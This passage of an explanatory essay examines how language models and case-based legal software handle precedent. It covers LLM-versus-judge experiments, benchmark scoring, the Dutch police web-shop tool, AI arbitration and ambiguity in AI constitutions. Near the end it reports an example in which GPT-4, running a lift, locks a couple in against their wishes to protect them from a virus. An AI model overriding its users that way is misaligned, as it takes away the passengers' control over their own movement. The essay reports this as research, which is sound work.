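| **Unsympathetic defendant** | Version 3 | Version 4 |

Someone who decides purely by precedent should treat versions 1 and 3 alike, and versions 2 and 4 alike. GPT-4o came close to this. Precedent strongly affected its decisions and sympathy did not, as with the law students in the earlier experiment. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried several prompts to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

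A second experiment tested how human judges and language models decide which jurisdiction's law should govern a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report on Posner's April 2026 lecture, the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made legal or factual errors, while the models applied the governing rules consistently and without mistakes.

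Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared about 50,000 decisions on short invented disputes by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, members of the public, and legal professionals, including judges. The humans balanced the legal rule against fairness. Fairness had little effect on the models' decisions when they were told to follow the law, and the law had little effect when they were told to do justice. The models' decisions also varied much less than the humans' did.

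Katz and Zamir found that supplying precedents had little effect on the models, which seems to conflict with Posner and Saran's finding that precedent strongly swayed GPT-4o in the war crimes case. Models told to apply a clear rule may already have been applying it, so a precedent that pointed the same way would not have changed their decisions. In the war crimes experiment, precedent was itself the law that the lower court had followed or ignored.

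In these experiments, models followed the law more strictly than judges did, including precedent in the war crimes case. The models were from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may behave differently. The participants also had the relevant law in front of them, so they did not have to do the difficult work of finding it and deciding how broadly it applied.

Following precedent strictly is good if the judges were simply favouring a likeable defendant. But judges may distinguish a precedent when a new fact justifies a different result, and they need some sense of fairness to recognise such a fact. A model that only applied Jo's stated rule would let Max stay up with his homework undone, even though Jack was free to distinguish her decision.

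Posner offers the related explanation that the models learn from the "official story" in published opinions, in which judges present their decisions as applications of rules, and have little access to the judges' actual motives. He also warns that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. This matters for precedent because later courts build on a court's reasons as well as its results.

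### Scoring cases that the law leaves open

Every score so far depends on an answer key. Drozdov and colleagues accepted a question only if its answer was objective enough for lawyers to agree on. They needed this rule for consistent grading, but the rule excludes disputes in which precedent permits either result. Even on the accepted questions, the lawyers who checked the grading agreed on only about 83 percent of individual items.

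When precedent left a past case open, checking whether a model picks the side that won doesn't measure whether it understands the law as it stood before the decision. Suppose a court could lawfully have decided for either party and chose the plaintiff. Its decision then joined the case base and made the plaintiff's victory the law. A benchmark that marks "defendant" as wrong is using the new case base to score an answer about the old one. It also marks "either side could win" as wrong, although that was the only accurate statement of the law before the decision.

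Such a test can even rank models in the wrong order. Imagine 100 past cases, of which precedent settled 70 and left 30 open.

| | Settled cases right | Open cases that match the outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A knows every precedent and guesses when the law is open | 70 of 70 | 15 of 30, on average | 85 |
| Model B misreads some precedents but has learned the judges' habits | 65 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 90 |

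Model B scores higher although it contains less legal knowledge. A litigant deciding whether to settle might reasonably prefer it, because the litigant needs a prediction. A forecast of the decision would not help a judge who has to decide an open case.

Language models' predictions of U.S. Supreme Court decisions show that this concern is realistic. Stillwell and Harrington (2026), in *Predicting the Court*, had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, predict every case argued in the term that began in October 2025. The usual accuracy measures overstated the models' ability. Much of their success in predicting individual justices' votes came from the Court's ordinary ideological alignment and owed little to analysis of the case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow technical grounds.

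Another problem with testing a model on past cases is that its training data may include the decisions or commentary on them. Testing only on cases decided after the model's training ended removes this problem, but existing law may still not settle how those cases should be decided.

When a legal question has no single right answer, researchers can still test a model by asking experts which of two answers is better. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, 2026), sixteen American law professors wrote answers to 40 questions from contracts courses and then judged 2,918 anonymous comparisons between human and AI answers. The AI answers won about 75 percent of the time. This is good evidence that models explain contract law well to students. It is weaker evidence that they can decide disputes, because a professor can prefer the better-argued answer and still think the other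 side should win.

Katz and Zamir compared the pattern of models' decisions with the pattern of humans' decisions, which does not require knowing the correct answers. This comparison can show that models are more rigid or less varied than humans, but a difference from human judges is not necessarily a fault.

A test based on the reason model would come closer to the legal question. A grader could check whether the language model recognises that a case is open and whether its reason for its choice is consistent with the earlier rankings. In the example of Max's Friday evening, a decision to send him to bed solely because of his dinner would fail. The test would catch a language model that breaks with precedent, without assuming that precedent dictates the result. People would still need to agree on the factors, and the test could not determine which of two permitted decisions was better.

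That last choice is about values, and models may differ on it. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, John Rizner, who works for a company that sells legal software, argues that choosing a language model is now a legal judgment. If one model tends to favour holding people to their contracts and another tends to favour letting them break the contract and pay damages, an office that chooses a model partly decides its open cases. Posner would leave such cases to people, even when the decision amounts to a coin toss, so that others can dispute the result.

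## Designing tools for law that courts keep changing

If people are to decide the cases that precedent leaves open, a tool has to recognise those cases and hand them over. To build one, a designer needs to keep three jobs apart. The trust ruling illustrates them:

- **Applying settled law:** A woman received trust property without paying for it, and nothing else about her case is unusual. The precedents require her to return it, and a program can work that out.
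- **Predicting a court:** A man in the same position has used the property as security for a loan, and no court has ruled on such loans. His lawyer wants to know his chances before advising him to settle.
- **Settling an open question:** A judge has to decide whether the loan lets him keep the property.

A tester can check an application of settled law against the precedents, and a prediction against what the court later does. The tester can't check the judge's choice this way, because the choice itself determines the answer. If a program outputs "must return the property" in all three situations, its users can't tell whether they are reading the law, a forecast or somebody's preference.

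### Why an open question needs authority

Suppose two programs contain every precedent and apply them without logical error, but one produces a result for the man with the loan and the other a result for the beneficiary. The precedents permit both results, so making the programs more accurate would not show anyone which to follow. A judge has the power to end the dispute by picking a result that the loser and the lower courts must accept. A program's reading does not become a precedent, however sensible it is, and another office may ignore it.

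Horner and colleagues met the same limit when they looked for an official answer key to score encoded rules against. They note that in some jurisdictions only the judiciary can give an authentic interpretation of a provision, and it does so only for provisions involved in disputes that reach a court.

A legislature could give a program's answers legal authority by passing a law that makes them binding. The people affected would still need a way to contest those answers, partly for fairness and partly because they may know relevant facts, such as a loan, that the program has no field for. New factors often enter case law because someone about to lose tells the judge a fact that earlier cases did not involve. If nobody could challenge the program, such facts would stop entering the law.

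Most people never go to court, so an office's interpretation of a rule is often final in practice, as the Home Office's interpretation of "settled" was for years. A tool should therefore label each answer with the job that produced it and name whoever chose any disputed interpretation.

### Qualified answers

The nationality program could attach a condition to its answer, such as "if he is of good character". An answer can also be qualified with a probability. Morello and colleagues tested a method called LOPA on the drug-stop cases. It gives each precedent a reliability score based on how often the court decided for the same side in the other cases where the precedent applied.

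A precedent with reliability p gets the weight ln(p/(1 − p)), leaving aside a correction for how often each side wins overall. A precedent that courts followed nine times in ten has a weight of about 2.2. One that they followed six times in ten has a weight of about 0.4, so five of these together count for slightly less than the first.

In one case the motorist was nervous, refused consent to a search and gave suspicious answers, and the annotators had also marked the factor "Other". Two precedents favoured the prosecution, while one with exactly the same four factors favoured the motorist. A simple count predicts a win for the prosecution, but LOPA correctly predicted that the motorist would win. LOPA needed an average of 2.47 precedents to explain a prediction, compared with 6.14 for a related method that counts every precedent as a vote.

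An office could set a confidence threshold, use the tool's answer only when its confidence is above that threshold, and refer all other questions to a person. Raising the threshold generally makes the tool's remaining answers more reliable but reduces their number.

These scores measure how courts have behaved, so they lag behind changes in the law. If a supreme court overrules a precedent that judges have followed for thirty years, the precedent's score is just as high the next day, and the new ruling has no track record. The scores therefore suit prediction, but a tool that applies settled law has to check first whether each precedent still has authority.

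### Declining to answer

Odekerken, Bex and Prakken (2023), in *Justification, stability and relevance for case-based reasoning with incomplete focus cases*, designed a system that declines to answer when precedent leaves a case free. A national police force uses a simplified version to identify fraudulent web shops, and the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2022) also reports that the Netherlands Police use algorithms of this type. The precedents are the analysts' own past decisions, and they bind under the a fortiori model. The researchers illustrate it with three:

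| Past shop | Trustmark | Terms page | Fake payment option | Complaints | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | 10 | Trustworthy |
| B | No | No | Yes | 5 | Fraudulent |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | 2 | Fraudulent |

A trustmark and a page of terms and conditions count in a shop's favour. Complaints and a fake payment option (one the shop displays but customers can't use) count against it.

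Now suppose a new shop has no trustmark and six complaints. The software has found no terms page but may have missed one. Nobody has tested the payment option, because someone would have to start buying something. This leaves four possible versions of the facts:

- If the payment option is fake, the decision on shop C makes the new shop fraudulent, with or without a terms page.
- If the payment option works, no precedent decides the case, again with or without a terms page.

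The program therefore tells the analyst to test the payment option and not to look for the terms page. If the option is fake, the case is "stable", meaning that nothing still unknown could change the result, and the analyst can stop investigating. If the option works, the program reports that precedent does not determine the result, so the analyst must decide.

Checking every version would soon become impractical, since six characteristics with six possible values each give 46,656 versions. Odekerken and colleagues prove that the program usually needs to check only two, the most and least favourable to the shop. If both give the same result, so does every version in between. This shortcut requires each characteristic to have one best and one worst possible value. Otherwise, no fast method works for every case unless P equals NP.

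A later version, *Precedent-based reasoning with incomplete information for human-in-the-loop decision support* (2024), also allows for uncertainty about the facts of the precedents. It adds a check on whether a person can decide an unstable case without making the case base contradictory.

A system like this can fail by declining too often, or by relying on bad precedents when it does answer. Both happened in a study of the Dutch office that decides whether people are medically fit to drive. Clear rules often settle an application automatically, and medical experts decide the rest. Nouwens, Borg and Prakken, in *An Application of Case-Based reasoning to Decision-Making in Dutch Administrative Law*, tested whether past decisions could help the experts. When precedent did not force a single result, their combined program copied the decision in the most similar past case. Their published counts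 give these results:

| | Test cases | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Precedent forced one decision | 2,926 | 93.7% |
| The program copied the most similar case | 4,704 | 89.7% |
| All | 7,630 | 91.2% |

An office that declined every unforced case, meaning one whose outcome precedent did not determine, would still have sent 62 percent of them to an expert. Over half of the unforced cases contained free-text notes, which the program could not rank as better or worse for the applicant.

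The 184 errors among the forced decisions are more worrying, because precedent had supposedly settled these cases. The errors came mainly from contradictions in the records. Of the 15,843 past cases without free text, only 54.5 percent were consistent with the others. Under the a fortiori model, if an expert once mistakenly recorded a nearly healthy applicant as unfit, the program must treat everyone in worse health as unfit too. A program that always copied the most similar case was slightly more accurate overall, at 91.8 percent.

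### Language models in front of a formal checker

Before a program can deduce legal conclusions, somebody has to turn documents into facts and rules. A language model can do much of this work and leave the deduction to a conventional program, whose steps people can inspect. This works well only if someone can see the model's errors.

Horner and colleagues had models translate part of an Australian telecommunications code on handling complaints into rules. Experts had written 52 rules for the same passages. A version of GPT-4o with extra training on the task wrote 45 rules, 36 of which matched the experts' in meaning. The models always correctly distinguished obligations from permissions and prohibitions. In the experiments that split the work into two steps, most errors came from choosing the basic terms rather than combining them into rules.

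One of their examples shows how a consistency check can miss an error. The code bars a supplier from closing a complaint unless the customer consents or the supplier has complied with certain clauses. The faulty translation contained four rules permitting closure but omitted the general ban. These rules don't contradict each other, so the check would pass them, but a supplier could close any complaint without breaking a rule.

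Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found the same kind of failure with GPT-4, now an old model. Three of GPT-4's four translations ran and looked plausible but encoded the wrong rule. Two imposed a duty on the wrong people, and in one of those the model's comments gave the correct expectation. Bae's results for Korean company law suggest that newer models make fewer mistakes, but a checker still can't detect a rule that is consistent but wrong. Running the rules on cases with known outcomes is a better test, if some of those cases involve the exceptions.

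When software extracts a fact unreliably, the police system keeps the alternatives as possible values instead of accepting the best guess. Facts extracted by a language model could go through the same stability check, and a person would then have to verify only the extractions that could change the result.

### Dated rules and the decisions behind them

When a court overrules a decision, the change usually applies to past events too, so a database needs more than a start and end date for each rule drawn from case law. It should at least record the decision the rule comes from, the court, the passage that supports the chosen wording, and the dates between which courts treated the decision as authority. A program can then report separately how current case law applies to a past event and whether earlier advice about that event was correct when it was given.

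Designers of AI agents must also choose which date's version of the law to apply. *Law at the Speed of AI*, published in November 2026, proposes a system called AULA, in which each agent has a digital legal instrument that a program evaluates whenever the agent acts. A "legal context clause" in the instrument incorporates the relevant legislation and court decisions as they stand when the agent acts.

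That is the right date for deciding what an agent may do, because it can't follow a judgment that no court has given yet. Using that date doesn't protect whoever is responsible for the agent if a court later interprets the law differently and applies that reading retroactively. The paper lists "consistency after the act" and remaining common-law liability among the limits of its design. The clause also depends on someone's statement of what the decisions require, so the problem of finding the ratio recurs for every judgment it includes.

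Wiles goes further and proposes writing some laws as code that machines execute directly. He demonstrates this with a robotic guard dog whose contract extends into its operating code. If a court reinterpreted the contract, the dog would follow the old reading until somebody changed its code.

### Reopening past results

When an analyst's decision contradicts the precedents in the police system, Odekerken and colleagues allow four responses. The analyst can leave the new decision out of the case base, remove the old decisions that conflict with it, correct the recorded facts of the old cases, or correct those of the new one. These responses keep the case base consistent, but none of them includes notifying the owners of shops the police have already classified.

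An office bound by a court has less choice, since it can't leave out a binding judgment because the judgment is inconvenient. Suppose a court rules that a shop with no trustmark, a terms page, a fake payment option and six complaints is trustworthy. That contradicts the decision on shop C, so the office withdraws C and adds the court's ruling. The results for other shops with the same features then change as follows:

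| Complaints | Before the ruling | After the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open | Trustworthy |
| 4 | Fraudulent | Trustworthy |
| 9 | Fraudulent | Open |

A program can automatically reverse the result for the shop with four complaints, but a person has to decide the case of the shop with nine again. The old reason for calling that shop fraudulent no longer applies, but the court did not clear shops with more than six complaints. If an analyst had classified the shop with one complaint as fraudulent while the question was still open, that decision would now be wrong too, even though it never relied on shop C. Running every stored case again is safer than searching only for decisions that cite shop C, because that search would miss the shop with one complaint.

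To do this, the office must keep the facts of each case as it understood them, and the reason for the result. It should mark shop C as overruled instead of deleting it, because it may have to explain old decisions. The program can then list the people affected, but what happens to them depends on the law. Time limits for appeals may have passed, and courts generally don't reopen disputes that have been finally settled. A legislature can also intervene, as Parliament did for the children of European workers.

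### One case through a combined design

Nouwens and colleagues explain forced decisions with a small tax example, which can also test these designs together. The issue is whether someone who moves abroad has changed their home country for tax. In the only precedent, a taxpayer had spent 12 months abroad and earned 60 percent of their income there, and the court held that the home country had changed. More months abroad and a higher percentage of income earned there favour a change.

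Suppose Ana has spent 18 months abroad. She earned 55 percent of her income there, or 65 percent if a bonus counts as earned there. She did the work for the bonus abroad, but a company in her old country paid it, and no court has decided where such a bonus is earned.

1. **Reading the documents.** A language model extracts the dates and payments and links each to a passage in Ana's papers. It records both percentages as possible. Ana checks the summary and can add any other fact she thinks should matter.
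2. **Finding the law.** The program selects the court decisions that have authority today. It keeps the tax office's own past decisions on a separate list, because they do not bind a court.
3. **Testing the extremes.** At 65 percent, Ana's case is stronger than the precedent on both counts, so her home country has changed. At 55 percent, precedent allows either result. The program reports that the outcome may depend on the bonus.
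4. **Interpreting the term.** More evidence would not help, since everyone agrees on the facts. An official has to decide what "earned abroad" means, and concludes that the bonus does not count.
5. **Deciding the open case.** Ana is now at 55 percent, so the official must also choose the result. He decides that her home country has not changed and writes down why. The program confirms that this does not contradict the precedent.
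6. **Telling Ana.** Her letter separates what precedent settled from the two choices the official made, names the official, and explains how to appeal.
7. **Learning from the appeal.** A court rules that the bonus counts, which puts Ana at 65 percent. Her home country has changed after all. The office adds the ruling, and the program runs its stored cases again to find other taxpayers with similar bonuses.

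The program does most of the reading and all of the comparison, and the official makes two decisions. If the office had stored the official's view of bonuses as an ordinary rule, the program would have applied that view to the next taxpayer as settled law.

The most dangerous mistake in this design would be to treat a case as settled when it isn't. Suppose the bonus clearly counted, but Ana had kept a family house in her old country. The program compares only months and percentages, so it would report that precedent requires a change, even though a court could distinguish the precedent because of the house. Ana therefore needs a chance to add facts in the first step, and a person has to read them.

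### Systems already in use

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers private dispute resolution, introduced an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. According to the AAA, both parties must agree to use it. They submit their claims and evidence and confirm that the software has summarised this material accurately. The software then applies the law and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary and issues. On its *AI Arbitrator* page, the AAA advertises savings of 35 to 45 percent in cost and 20 to 25 percent in time.

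Under this design, a human arbitrator "remains responsible for the decision and the signed award", according to an AAA official quoted in Akin Gump's *International Arbitration*. The award binds the parties because they agreed to arbitrate, and that agreement also limits what the award can settle. An award does not normally bind anyone in a later dispute, so it doesn't settle an open point of law for other builders.

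The design handles precedent less well. The AAA trained the system on its own past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. Past awards are good evidence of how arbitrators decide, but they lack the ranking that courts use to determine which decision to follow. If a court changes the law of construction contracts, every award in the training data that relied on the old rule becomes misleading, and the human arbitrator has to notice this.

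A signature also proves little about how carefully someone reviewed a draft. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian decision set aside an arbitral award for relying too heavily on AI. The article raises the questions of how much reliance is too much and how anyone would detect it in an award that lacks obvious signs such as invented cases. Under this approach, an award can fail even if its conclusion is right, because the parties were entitled to an arbitrator's judgment. A designer could make the review easier to verify by having the arbitrator record a view on each disputed point before seeing the draft, though that would reduce the advertised savings.

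The police system for web shops is used inside a public body, whose analysts make the final decision. Its case base holds their past decisions, so an answer consistent with them shows that the police are treating shops alike. A court may still find that the police have treated all of them wrongly. The Dutch driving office has only been studied in an experiment. Nouwens and colleagues concluded that a support tool for its medical experts may be feasible, but that this needs further investigation. Courts are also writing rules for their own use of AI. Most have issued scattered practice directions, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court of India turned to draft regulations instead, according to *Beyond the Courtroom* on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog.

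### Rules written for AI models

Developers also write rules in ordinary language for how AI models should behave, and models then judge whether a response complies. He et al. argue that these rules are as ambiguous as statutes but lack the institutions that limit ambiguity in law, such as appeals, a hierarchy of rules and stare decisis. In one of their examples, GPT-4 controls a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots from letting humans come to harm. After a passenger mentions a lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple ask for the lobby, and the model shuts them in to keep them safe. It later lets them out on the grounds that holding them longer might do more harm.

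To measure the ambiguity, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. Five open models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, there was disagreement in more than 85 percent of them.

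The researchers measure disagreement with entropy, H = −Σ p(y) log p(y), where p(y) is the share of judges who give verdict y. With yes-or-no verdicts and logarithms to base 2, entropy is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

One remedy copies the principles judges use to interpret statutes. The researchers told all five models to use the same method, such as reading the words narrowly or reading them broadly for their purpose. In 5,000 conversations, they tried twelve methods on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. For every rule, entropy was the highest or nearly the highest when the models had no method. But a method that helped with one rule did not always help with another.

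The other remedy copies legislatures and agencies, which rewrite unclear rules. A small model proposed new wordings, and a larger one judged them under all twelve methods. Average entropy fell sharply on 5,000 conversations that the rewriting had not used:

| Subject of the rule | Original duty | Revised duty | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torture and cruelty | Discourage and oppose | Not promote or condone | 0.265 | 0.027 |
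| Privacy, property and reputation | Respect | Not infringe | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and expression | Respect | Not violate | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | Minimise | Prioritise reducing | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Long-term risks to humanity | Minimise | Prioritise reducing | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of the seven human reviewers saw no substantial change of meaning in these revisions, but the change to the rule on torture looks substantial. A neutral account of medieval torture that takes no moral position satisfies the revised rule but arguably violates the original. The paper acknowledges that this rule shifted, though its discussion swaps the two versions. Some of the improvement may come from the revised rule requiring less of the model, since almost any reply about cooking avoids promoting torture, while judges can disagree about whether it opposes torture.

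He and colleagues accept that more consistent judgments may not match what the rule's author intended. Their remedies, an agreed method of interpretation and clearer wording, also omit the part of the legal system most important to this comparison, an authority that decides when a new situation divides the judges again and whose decisions later judges must follow. A developer could appoint people to rule on such cases and give their rulings to the models as precedents. The models would then need to work out how far each ruling extends and when a new conversation differs enough to justify a different result.
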